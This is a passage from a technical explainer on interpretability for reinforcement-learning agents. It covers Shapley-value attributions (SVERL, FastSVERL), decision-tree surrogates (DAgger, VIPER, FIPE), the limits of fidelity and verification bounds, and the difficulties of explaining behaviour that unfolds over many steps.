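The same grid shows that a feature can have a negative attribution for performance. In the bottom-right square, the correct move is north. An agent that observes only y, which places it in the bottom row, goes east a third of the time, compared with one time in seven if it observes neither coordinate. Observing y alone therefore worsens its performance, and y gets an attribution of −1/6. The agent can act correctly from x alone, and x gets +1/3. Over the whole grid, Beechey and colleagues report global contributions of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

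The local version suits questions about one decision, such as what the vehicle relied on at the first junction. The global version is more like a sensor failure that lasts the whole drive, and it can be better for deciding where an owner should spend money on road signs.

Beechey and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any action, each feature's behaviour attributions average exactly zero over the visited states, so this average cannot show how much a feature matters overall. The attributions cancel because Shapley values measure departures from the average. In the road-sign example, the arrow adds 0.25 to the probability of a right turn at the first sign and subtracts 0.25 at the second. Attributions for predictions also average zero. Those for outcomes need not, although Beechey and colleagues are unsure how useful their average is.

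### A game of Mastermind

In Mastermind, a player guesses a secret code and receives clues after each guess. Beechey and colleagues use a tiny version with two-letter codes made from A and B, so there are four possible codes, and the agent has three guesses. A position clue counts the letters in the right place, and a misplaced clue counts right letters in the wrong place. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess. In the episode they explain, the code is AB and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB.

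| Guess | Explaining the action | Explaining the return | Explaining the value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | empty bottom row, positive | nothing | empty bottom row, negative |
| BA | position clue, positive | position clue, positive | position clue, negative |
| AB | previous guess and its clues, positive | previous guess and its clues, positive | previous guess and its clues, positive |

At the start, the empty bottom row shows that the game has just begun, so the agent guesses AA. The empty row also lowers the value estimate, because an agent that knows nothing will probably need more guesses. But it has no effect on the return, since all four opening guesses are equally good.

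After the guess AA, the position clue is 1, so the code is AB or BA. Seeing the clue helps the agent choose a sensible guess, which raises its return. But the same clue lowers a forecaster's prediction of that return. A clue of 0 would have revealed the code as BB, and the agent would have lost no more points, while a clue of 1 leaves an even chance of another wrong guess and an expected return of −0.5.

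By the last guess, the clues identify the code. They determine the action, secure the best possible return and raise the value estimate, so all three explanations agree.

The action and return columns show that the agent needed the position clue at the second guess. A developer who saw only the value-estimate column might think the clue had harmed the agent.

### Plausible stories about the wrong numbers

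Shapley values measure how much a feature contributed but don't explain why, and people readily supply a reason. The 2023 paper did this unintentionally when it reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to performance than its x coordinate in a simulated taxi task. Its explanation was that knowing x without y could lead the agent to attempt a pickup in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty.

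In 2025, Beechey and colleagues disclosed that they had swapped the two coordinates. In the corrected results, x contributes more than y. They say their original discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the coalitions that a Shapley value averages over. The method's designers found a convincing explanation for the wrong numbers, so ordinary users probably will too.

They treated a puzzling result in Minesweeper more carefully. Some unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for the return, and they suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check, they computed attributions for the probability of opening each square, and these were positive, as the hypothesis predicted. A direct test like this takes little work once the attributions have led to a hypothesis.

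### Learning the attributions with neural networks

Exact SVERL values quickly become impractical to compute. The amount of computation grows with the number of states multiplied by 2ⁿ for n features, and computing them for the outcome game also requires an expected return for every combination of state and coalition. A version of Mastermind with only 53 states and 8 features has 13,568 such combinations.

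Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace these calculations with neural networks. Their method, FastSVERL, trains up to three of them:

1. A behaviour network sees a state with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities.
2. An outcome network learns the expected return for any combination of explained state and visible features. During training, the agent acts on the behaviour network's output in the explained state and normally elsewhere.
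3. An attribution network sees the full state and outputs a Shapley value for every feature at once.

The behaviour network can't predict the agent's action perfectly, because several states may look the same once some features are masked. It minimises its squared error by predicting the average over those states, which is exactly the conditional value SVERL uses. Missing features can be replaced with a special marker because this separate network, unlike the agent, was trained to handle it.

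The attribution network uses the same weights as KernelSHAP. For the probability of an action, it minimises the average of

$$\Big|\,v(K) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in K} \hat\phi_i(s,a)\,\Big|^2$$

over states, actions and coalitions. The method then adds an equal correction to every feature so that the attributions sum to the required total. Once trained, the network explains a new state in a single pass.

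Beechey and Şimşek could calculate the exact answers for the 53-state version of Mastermind, and there the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.1, or ten percentage points for a probability, so falling below this threshold doesn't alone guarantee a precise explanation.

Errors also pass from one network to the next. The outcome network was less accurate when it used the learned behaviour network instead of exact values, and the attribution network reproduced the errors in whatever it learned from. An explanation of a return therefore relies on three approximations, and an explanation of an action on two.

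One shortcut avoids training a behaviour network. It picks a single visited state that matches the present one on the visible features, and uses the agent's action probability there as the target. Each target is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. For explanations of actions, this halved total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values.

The shortcut saves little computation when explaining returns, because most of the computation goes into the outcome network. It also depends on finding matching states. In a large task, the log may contain few other states that match the present one on many features, as happened with the continuous data that Sundararajan and Najmi studied.

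### What remains unchecked at scale

Beechey and Şimşek also trained FastSVERL on much larger versions of Mastermind, the largest with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Those 36 features form about 69 billion coalitions, far too many for an exact calculation. The networks converged after roughly 0.6 to 1.3 million training updates, and larger games did not always need more updates.

| Features | States, at least | Final loss, action attributions | Final loss, return attributions |
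|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 0.0013 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 0.0010 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 0.0019 | 0.76 |

These losses show that training was stable, but they measure only how well the attribution network fits the output of the earlier networks, which may be wrong, and not whether the attributions are accurate. The loss can also stay above zero even when the attributions are exact, because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce interactions between features.

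The small losses for actions are less impressive than they look. These games have 81 possible guesses, so an agent that puts all its probability on one guess gives the other 80 a probability of zero. A behaviour network that output zero for every guess would have a loss of about 0.012. The actual networks reached 0.0036 to 0.0038, about 30% of that.

The losses for returns are harder to judge because returns have a wider range than probabilities, and the range grows with the number of guesses allowed. The loss rose almost fivefold between the smallest and largest games, but the growth in range would multiply a squared error by only about 2.5. Beechey and Şimşek have no proof that the outcome network converges, and they trained it for a fixed number of updates because its own loss doesn't clearly show when to stop.

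Beechey and Şimşek illustrate the largest game with one board, on which the agent has made four guesses and is about to play CCCB. The second, third and fourth guesses receive much higher attributions than the first, which receives almost none. They consider this logical because, in their view, the first guess is redundant once the later guesses show that the code contains one B and three Cs.

By the rules of the game, the first clue isn't redundant, because it is the only one that rules out CCBC. The later guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The first guess, AACA, had one letter in the right place. The code contains no A, so that letter must be the C in third position.

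The near-zero attribution could still be right, if the agent ignores the first clue, or it could be an error in the networks. Nobody can tell which from the picture, because the exact values are unknown. A few direct queries would help more, since changing the first clue and asking for the agent's next guess would show whether it uses the clue.

Beechey and Şimşek say that user studies and practical deployments are essential for finding out whether such explanations help people and under what conditions the approximations become unreliable. The 2025 framework paper also calls for user studies. So far, the case for SVERL rests on mathematics and on small games in which the researchers already had a good idea of the answer.

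### Objections and later variants

The dispute over conditional replacement also applies to SVERL. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), which is about models in general, objects that conditional Shapley values are subject to "causal reversion", in which credit passes from a cause to its effect. For instance, when rain makes a vehicle slow down, credit can pass from the rain to the wipers.

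Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so features with no role are rare outside contrived examples. They also think an agent's reaction to an impossible state can't be interpreted. Marginal replacement can still be used in their framework, and they leave the choice to the user.

SVERL's outcome attributions measure only how useful a feature is as information for the agent's decisions. A feature can affect the return through the environment's dynamics and still get an attribution of zero. Suppose a vehicle can see whether the road is icy, and ice slows it on every route, but it drives the same way with or without ice. The ice lowers the return, but hiding it from the vehicle doesn't change how it drives, so the feature gets zero.

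Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, want to explain an agent's habits, such as a robotaxi braking too hard near cyclists. Some habits can't be seen in any single action. In their example, a music service plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, and only the frequency is strange. Rachum and colleagues propose expressing the habit as a number computed from the policy and using that number instead of the return in SVERL's characteristic function. They have not implemented this.

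Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, change the players instead. They study a robot policy that receives camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. Each player is one type of input during one phase of the task, such as the wrist camera while the arm approaches an object. To evaluate a coalition, they replace the inputs outside it, rerun the task from the start and record whether the robot succeeds. Later observations come from the altered run, so the effects of an early change carry through to the end.

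In 25 of 30 simulated manipulation tasks, the most important type of input changed from one phase to another, which a single score per sensor for the whole task would have hidden. In some runs, the robot lost an early input and its arm never returned to the original path, but it still completed the task. Comparing movements alone would therefore have overstated how much that input mattered to completing the task.

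The reruns take a lot of computation. Kim and Park use 128 random orders of the players, so a task with three phases and four types of input would need more than 1,600 runs. They replace camera images mainly with an average image, which no camera would record, so the concern about unrealistic inputs applies to their results too. To check this choice, they repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images.

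*ReShap* (2026) explains the actions of agents with many inputs and several kinds of action. It uses the attributions as a step towards a readable policy that imitates the agent.

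## Global surrogates: a readable copy of the whole policy

A global surrogate is a single readable copy of the agent's whole policy, whereas LIME fits a new model around each decision. *ReShap* uses a method typical of current work. It runs the trained policy for many episodes, records every state the agent visits and the action it takes there, and fits decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to the full record.

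Most researchers choose decision trees. A tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the distance exceeds 5 miles, and each chain of answers ends in a leaf labeled with an action. The depth of a tree is the length of its longest chain, and its nodes are the questions and leaves together. A person can take in a tree of depth 3 at a glance because it has at most 8 leaves, but a tree of depth 15 can have more than 32,000.

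### Fidelity

The usual test of a copy is its fidelity, which Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, define as the percentage of times it takes the same action as the original. If π is the original, $\hat\pi$ the copy and d a distribution over states,

$$\text{fidelity}_d = \Pr_{s \sim d}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

Analysts normally train and test the surrogate on states the original policy visits, keeping the test states out of the training data. Even then, high fidelity may mean little if one action dominates. If a vehicle drives straight on 95% of the time, a tree with a single leaf, "straight on", has 95% fidelity but explains none of the turns.

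Fidelity also differs from performance. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Vasic and colleagues made copies with fidelities of 97% and over 99%, and all of them earned the maximum reward of 200. In a simulated moon landing, the original averaged 190.9 points and one copy scored over 260. That copy may land better, but it must land differently from the agent it is supposed to explain.

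### One question copies all three vehicles

A tree with one question perfectly copies all three road-sign agents on the signs they visit. The question can be whether the arrow points right or whether the distance is 10 miles. Both separate (right, 10) from (left, 2), so the tree-fitting software has to break the tie, perhaps by column order. The table shows each tree's fidelity on the visited signs and on all four possible signs.

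| Agent copied | Visited signs, either tree | All signs, tree that uses the arrow | All signs, tree that uses the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow agent | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Distance agent | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Two-condition agent | 100% | 75% | 75% |

An owner who fits a tree to the distance agent's log may therefore get "turn right if the arrow points right", with 100% fidelity. The rule predicts every turn the vehicle makes as long as the signs are intact, but it falsely implies that rust on the mileage would do no harm.

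With query access, the analyst could label all four signs and fit a tree with up to two questions, which would match each agent exactly. In a larger task, the analyst has to choose which unvisited states to query.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

When a copy of an agent takes a wrong action, it may reach a state the original never visits, where it has no training data and is likely to go wrong again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can accumulate. Let J be the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If the copy disagrees with the original in a fraction ε of the states the original visits, then

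$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose ε is 1% and an episode lasts 100 steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the copy would make one per episode on average. If the first mistake always led to a region where every later action was wrong, the average would be about 37. Mistakes do not compound this badly in every task, but Ross and colleagues point to examples in which the total loss grows with the square of the episode's length.

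Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. They designed it for training controllers from demonstrations, and tested it on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. To copy an agent with it, the analyst

1. runs the original, records its states and actions, and fits a first copy;
2. runs the copy and records the states that the copy reaches;
3. asks the original what it would do in each of those states;
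4. adds the answers to the earlier data and fits a new copy to everything;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4, and keeps the copy that does best in validation.

The training data thus include states that the copy reaches through its own mistakes. DAgger needs only the original's chosen actions, so it is a black-box method, but a log of those actions is not enough. The analyst must be able to let the copy act and query the original in the states the copy reaches, which usually requires a simulator.

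After enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any copy of the permitted kind could achieve on the states gathered in N rounds. The factor u is the largest drop in performance that a single wrong action can cause if the original takes over immediately afterwards. When the original can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total drop grows in proportion to T. When one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, as when the pole falls in cart-pole, u is about as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

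DAgger does not solve the road-sign problem. If a tree copies the distance agent by using the arrow, it drives right and then left, like the original. It never reaches (right, 2), so the analyst never queries the original on that sign, and further rounds only add more of the same data.

### VIPER and the cost of the worst action

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although many are harmless. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which concentrates on the states where a mistake could be expensive. It uses the original's value function, V(s), and its Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the original policy from then on. The weight of a state is the loss from taking the worst action there:

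$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

VIPER collects data as DAgger does. Before fitting each tree, it resamples the data, drawing each state with probability proportional to its weight. A state where every action leads to the same return has a weight of zero, so it is never sampled.

The motivation is a tighter bound:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T\,\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

J is now the negative of the return, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the average weighted error. DAgger's bound multiplies every error by u, the most return a mistake can lose in any state. The new bound weights each error by the most return a mistake can lose in that particular state, so a copy can differ freely from the original policy where mistakes lose little. Bastani and colleagues prove this for a general version of the algorithm that requires a convex loss. Trees don't have a convex loss, so the bound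 motivates VIPER but doesn't guarantee its performance.

The arrow agent can finish from either road, so VIPER gives its first turn a weight of 8 − 8 = 0 and its second a weight of 9 − (−1) = 10. The first tree therefore trains only on (left, 2) and always turns left. When this tree drives, it reaches (right, 2), where the arrow agent turns right. The next tree has to separate (left, 2) from (right, 2), and only the arrow distinguishes them, so VIPER finds the correct rule.

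For the other two agents, both visited signs have a weight of 10, because a left turn at the first junction would make them fail the drive. The first tree already imitates both agents perfectly at those signs, and the choice between arrow and distance is again arbitrary. VIPER identified the arrow agent's rule only because its first copy of that agent made a mistake and took the other road.

VIPER is not fully a black-box method because it needs a Q-function. For networks that produce only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. Repeated queries give estimates of these probabilities, but the weight depends on the least likely action, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

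The 2018 results made VIPER the standard method for comparison. In the Atari game Pong, its 769-node tree won every point, as the original policy did, while DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to get the same score. A 31-node tree never missed the ball in test runs of a simplified Pong, and a tree with one question and two leaves balanced the cart-pole. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 points and the network scored 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

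The Pong agent processed screen images, while the tree that copied it used a short list of numbers such as the ball's position and speed. The tree's questions therefore can't show which parts of the image the network responded to. They show only that those numbers are enough to play equally well.

### Copies that act alike and copies that score alike

Bastani and colleagues justify their weights with an example in which the copy that disagrees with the original less often also gets less reward. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The original walks left and, one step before the end, goes through a side door to a reward of T, the number of steps allowed. The right-hand end has a slightly smaller reward. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the original once, at the door, and gets no reward because it walks past. A copy that always goes right disagrees at every step except the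 last but gets almost as much reward as the original. VIPER's loss favours this second copy, whereas counting disagreements would favour the first.

The second copy is the better choice for deployment, but it explains the original badly. "It goes right" is wrong, whereas "it goes left" describes almost all of the original's route. VIPER was designed to produce policies that people could verify and use, so its preference for reward suits that purpose. It is much less suitable for an analyst if the original will stay in service.

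In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) make this objection and propose FIPE, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the score used to decide whether to keep a new copy. They tested it on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The table compares trees from the three methods and a FIPE copy that uses a support vector machine, a classifier harder to read than a tree.

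| Copy | 3 marines a side: agreement | 3 marines a side: games won | 8 marines a side: agreement | 8 marines a side: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, the penalty greatly raised agreement and the copies also won more often. In the larger one, three copies each agreed with the original about 77% of the time, but their win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%. Fidelity doesn't show which decisions make up the other 23%, and the copies evidently went wrong in very different places. An analyst who reports fidelity should therefore also run the copy and report its return, because a large gap between the two policies' returns means the copy has missed something that matters.

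Researchers sometimes report only that the copy earns a similar return, which doesn't prove that it acts like the original. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. Copying each agent separately can spoil their coordination, because each tree learns to cooperate with the original networks rather than the other trees. MAVIPER therefore grows the trees together and predicts what the unfinished ones will do. When a single tree with a depth of at most 6 played alongside the original networks, it achieved at least 75% of their performance in most settings.

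In one of the games Milani and colleagues tested, two defenders must cover two targets without revealing to an adversary which one is real. MAVIPER's two trees each relied mostly on the position of a different target, while separately trained trees both concentrated on the real one. This explains why MAVIPER's trees defended better. It doesn't show that the networks divide the targets in the same way, because the researchers measured how well the trees performed, not how closely they matched the networks. Their stated aim is to deploy the trees instead of the networks.

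### Size against fidelity

Copies grow large partly because each question in an ordinary tree concerns one feature. If the original changes its action along a slanted line, the tree has to approximate the line with a staircase. Vasic and colleagues show this in a square grid where the best action changes along the diagonal. VIPER's tree needed 9 nodes for a grid five squares wide and 21 nodes for one ten squares wide. Their own model, MoËT, first uses weighted sums of the features to choose among several small trees, and it needed 3 nodes at every size. For cart-pole, the small trees shrank to single leaves and the whole policy became one inequality. The copy pushes the cart right if

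$$2.18\,x + 7.22\,\dot{x} + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\dot\theta > -1$$

and left otherwise, where $x$ and $\dot x$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. This is short and over 99% faithful, though most people would find it harder to picture than a few yes-or-no questions. Milani and colleagues decided that the gain over VIPER was too small to justify the more complicated structure. For some readers a formula may be the natural form. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) distils an agent that trades in financial markets into a linear policy.

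When a tree is too small to reproduce the original policy, training it to imitate that policy can waste some of its leaves. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, limited trees to depth 3 and compared VIPER with a solver that searches directly for the tree with the highest return. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible, VIPER scored 0.19 and the solver 0.68 in a large version of Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice. VIPER's tree used some of its leaves for a part of the lake that the original policy often crosses but the tree never reaches. Within two hours, the solver matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks, but VIPER led by 0.80 to 0.43 in noughts and crosses, which has the most states.

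*SPOT* (2025) also recommends optimising the tree directly for return. Trees made this way are useful controllers, but they don't explain an existing agent, because the search doesn't use one. In a three-dimensional navigation task, an exact copy of the best policy needed 68 questions, while the solver found a tree of 7 questions that earned the same return. So an agent can be far more complicated than its task requires, and any faithful copy of such an agent has to include the unnecessary complications. A short tree that performs well then describes the task better than it describes the agent.

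In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten trained agents into decision trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Most of the copies earned nearly as much reward as the original agents, but three did not.

| Task | Original's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
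| Moon landing, two-way choice of engines | 149 | 233 |

In this version of the moon landing, each engine is either on or off. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the original policy had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. For the two robots, they suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes VIPER as unsuited to continuous control and to tasks with many input dimensions.

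Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method removes the branches that the tree uses least often, reruns the tree, and restores any branch whose removal lowers the reward too much. A cart-pole tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. In another version of the moon landing, a tree of 1,024 leaves averaged 236.5 points and its pruned version with 32 leaves averaged 206.4, though scores varied so much between episodes that small differences mean little. After each cut, the method checks the reward but not whether the tree still agrees with the original. It can therefore delete a rare behavior that an investigator is looking for if that behavior has little effect on the average score.

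Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured the fidelity of decision trees that copied the policies of simulated drones, which search a grid for targets and message one another. Trees of depth 10 matched the original policies' actions 91.2% of the time, and trees of depth 15 matched them 97.9% of the time. At depth 20 the figure was 98.3%, and the number of leaves per drone had risen from about 1,800 to about 4,200. Trees of either size are too large to read as a whole, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

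The choice of features mattered more than the depth. With the drones' 14 raw observations, fidelity at depth 15 was only 78.2%. The higher fidelity came from features that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. These features also make the tree easier to read, but they are the researchers' concepts, and a network may combine its raw inputs differently.

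### What a proof about the copy establishes

Bastani and colleagues built VIPER because trees are much easier to verify than networks. For example, they calculated how far the inputs in Pong could shift before the tree changed its action, which took under 3 seconds per state. A tool for checking networks took 12 seconds to 11 minutes on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

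Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the 31-node tree for simplified Pong never loses. The proof failed because the checker found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball gets past it. They fixed this by adding a question to the tree, then proved that the repaired tree always returns the ball. This proof doesn't apply to the original network. The network didn't have the same fault, but they note that it might have others, which they had no way of finding.

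Fidelity can in principle carry a result from the copy to the original. Until their first disagreement, the two act identically. If they disagree in a fraction ε of states, the chance of any disagreement in an episode of H steps is at most Hε. Farooq and Iqbal therefore bound the original's probability of an accident, $p$, by the copy's probability, $\hat p$:

$$p \le \hat p + H\varepsilon$$

Their verified model of the trees has a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. But with 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, Hε is 4.2, and a bound above 1 does not restrict a probability. To guarantee that the networks stay below the 1% limit, fidelity would have to be at least 99.9965%.

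Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless here, and instead ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of them, and the other safety figures compared were also within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. The mission results differed more. The model put the drones' chance of finding every target in time at 43.8%, while under the networks they did so in 48.2% of episodes. The disagreements between the trees and the networks were concentrated in crowded areas, but only 7% occurred when drones were close to colliding, which probably explains why the safety results transferred so well.

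These simulations are good evidence about the networks with or without the trees. The trees help people see which conditions lead to a collision, but the simulated estimate is still not a proof. It covers only drones that start at random positions, as they did in training.

For small tasks, results can be calculated from the network itself, without a copy, as Gross did for survival probabilities in the sepsis study. Farooq and Iqbal say that existing tools of this kind handle only single agents. For larger systems, the simplest way to make a proof about the tree apply to the deployed policy is to deploy the tree instead of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended.

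### Trees put into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAgger to train a decision tree that copies the agent. To explain an action, they follow the tree to the leaf for the current state and give the conditions along that path to a language model, with a description of the task. The language model then writes the explanation in ordinary language. They present the method as needing only observed states and actions, but DAgger also needs the agent's actions in states that the tree reaches.

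Their main test was a simulated rescue mission with a medic, who treats victims, and an engineer, who clears rubble. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the true reason for each action. Under one strategy the engineer explores every room first, and under another it clears rubble as soon as it finds any. Some actions fit either strategy. When an agent that was exploring first took one of these actions, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of cases if it had the tree's path. It was never right when it had examples of the agent's past behaviour instead, or no information about behaviour, because it assumed that a rescuer would clear rubble first.

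The path was less helpful for details. In the same cases, GPT-4 named the agent's specific goal only 35% of the time. It also predicted the next action poorly when the agent was about to complete a goal. For agents that cleared rubble first, its accuracy was 40%, compared with 75% when it had examples of past behaviour. The path contains only the conditions for the present action, so it gives little information about what the agent will do afterwards.

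Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move. With explanations based on the tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on past behaviour. The results did not differ significantly from those with explanations by a human expert. Yet when participants compared explanations directly, they did not significantly prefer the tree-based ones to those based on past behaviour. Some liked an explanation even though they admitted it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of some other agent.

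Participants also failed to recognise hallucinations, false statements that the language model had added. Using the tree's path made these much less common, but it can't correct an error in the tree. If the owner of the distance agent has a tree that uses the arrow, the language model's explanation will be that the vehicle turned right because the arrow pointed right. That explanation is false, even though it agrees with the tree and every recorded drive. Zhang and colleagues accept that explanations aren't guaranteed to match the agent's real decision process, and argue that they need only be faithful enough for their purpose. This one is faithful enough to predict the vehicle's next turn on a road with intact signs.

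## When the agent acts over many steps

An analyst can test a classifier by changing an input and comparing the two answers. With an agent, the analyst must also decide how long the change lasts, and the change may lead the agent into situations later in the run that it would not otherwise have met.

### One false reading or many

The permutation importance calculation for the vehicle's return replaced a feature's value at every junction. An analyst could instead replace it at only one junction, or draw a single false value at the start and keep it for the whole drive, as if the sensor had jammed. The table shows the average number of points the vehicle loses under each choice, with the replacement values drawn from the log as before.

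| Agent and altered feature | First junction only | Second junction only | New value at each junction | One value for the whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow agent, arrow | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Distance agent, distance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Two-condition agent, arrow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-condition agent, distance | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

A random arrow at only the first junction doesn't hurt the arrow agent's performance, but a jammed arrow makes the agent fail every time. It fails because the vehicle turns the same way twice, while every route to the goal has one left turn and one right turn.

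The losses at single junctions don't add up to the loss over the whole drive. The distance agent loses 5 points when given a random distance at either junction alone, and it also loses 5 when given one at both, because a second wrong turn can cancel the first. The two-condition agent even does better with a random distance at both junctions than at the first alone.

This problem affects any score based on the return, including Shapley values for outcomes. In the grid where the way north is blocked, the local game of Beechey and colleagues hides the coordinates whenever the agent is in the starting square, which lowers the return by 6 points. Hiding them for a single step would lower it by only 6/7 of a point, since the agent would see them again on its next try. LIME and other explanations of a single action avoid the problem, but they can't show what a lasting fault would do.

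The remedy is to imitate the fault the owner is worried about, such as a moment of glare or a sensor that stays jammed, and to report which fault the test used. This requires a simulator or a place where failures do no harm. If half the drives fail, the average return over 100 drives has a standard error of 0.5 points. At 100 episodes per test, testing three kinds of fault on each of 47 features, the number in the sepsis study, would take 14,100 episodes.

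### Roads missing from the log

A random distance at the first junction lowers the distance agent's score by 5 points only because the agent misreads the sign on the other road, (right, 2). The loss therefore depends on how the agent handles the other road as well as how it uses the distance at the first junction.

To separate the two, the analyst can place each vehicle directly at (right, 2) with all its inputs intact. The arrow agent earns 9 points from there, and the distance agent earns −1. One run per starting state is enough if both the agent and the environment are deterministic. The owner could then remove the loss at the first junction by teaching the distance agent to handle the other road, without improving the signs.

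Conditional replacement also becomes unreliable in unfamiliar states. Suppose the analyst hides the distance at (right, 2) and looks in the old log for signs with a right arrow. The only match is (right, 10), so the distance agent takes 10 as the distance, turns right and reaches the goal. Hiding the only feature it uses appears to help it. DAgger corrects drifting surrogates by collecting data in the states they reach. The same approach would work for replacement values, but it requires a simulator.

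### Inputs that the agent caused

Some of an agent's inputs record its earlier actions, as the previous fluid dose did for the sepsis policy. If such an input ranks high in importance, the agent may be repeating what it did before, or the input may be a good indicator of the current situation.

A vehicle could ignore the signs and use only a record of its last turn. It would turn right if it had not turned yet, and otherwise turn the opposite way from last time. On this map it would reach the goal from either road, because its last turn shows exactly where it is, even though the rule looks like a mindless habit.

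An analyst can test the importance of that turn in two ways. The first is to let the vehicle turn right and then change the record to "left". The vehicle turns right again at the second junction, fails and loses 10 points. The second is to force the vehicle to turn left at the first junction. The record is then correct, so the vehicle turns right at the second junction and loses no points. The vehicle's score therefore depends on whether the record is accurate, but not on which way the vehicle first turned.

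Permutation importance, LIME and Shapley values with marginal replacement edit the record without changing the past. Conditional replacement splits the credit between the record and the signs that accompany it. A surrogate could match the log perfectly using any one of the record, the arrow or the distance. Editing the record requires only querying the agent, but forcing a different action requires a rerun. For the sepsis policy, we would give a simulated patient a different dose, let the patient's condition respond and then see what the policy prescribes.

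An earlier action can also affect the outcome through later ones. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives the example of an agent that first picks 0 or 1 at random. A later step copies that choice 90% of the time, and the outcome is the average of the two. In a run where both were 1, redrawing the first choice lowers the expected outcome by 0.5 if the later step copies as it did before. If the analyst holds the later step at 1, the expected outcome falls by only 0.25, so half of the effect passes through the later step.

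The second calculation estimates the direct effect from behaviour that the agent would rarely show, because the later step would stay at 1 only one time in ten if the first choice changed to 0. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the held actions are.

### Observations that are no longer in view

Suppose a vehicle reads the first sign, turns right and remembers to turn left at the next junction. If permutation importance, LIME and Shapley values alter only the current input at that junction, they all give zero to the second sign and miss the influence of the first. A surrogate fitted to the current inputs wrongly attributes the left turn to the second sign, even though it has 100% fidelity on the log.

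In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) extended Shapley values to models with memory. They studied a recurrent neural network, which reads events one at a time and carries a summary of the past, called the hidden state, from each event to the next. TimeSHAP changes the events themselves and runs the network on the altered history from the beginning. Freezing the hidden state instead would explain only the current event, and treating it as one more feature would give the whole past a single score.

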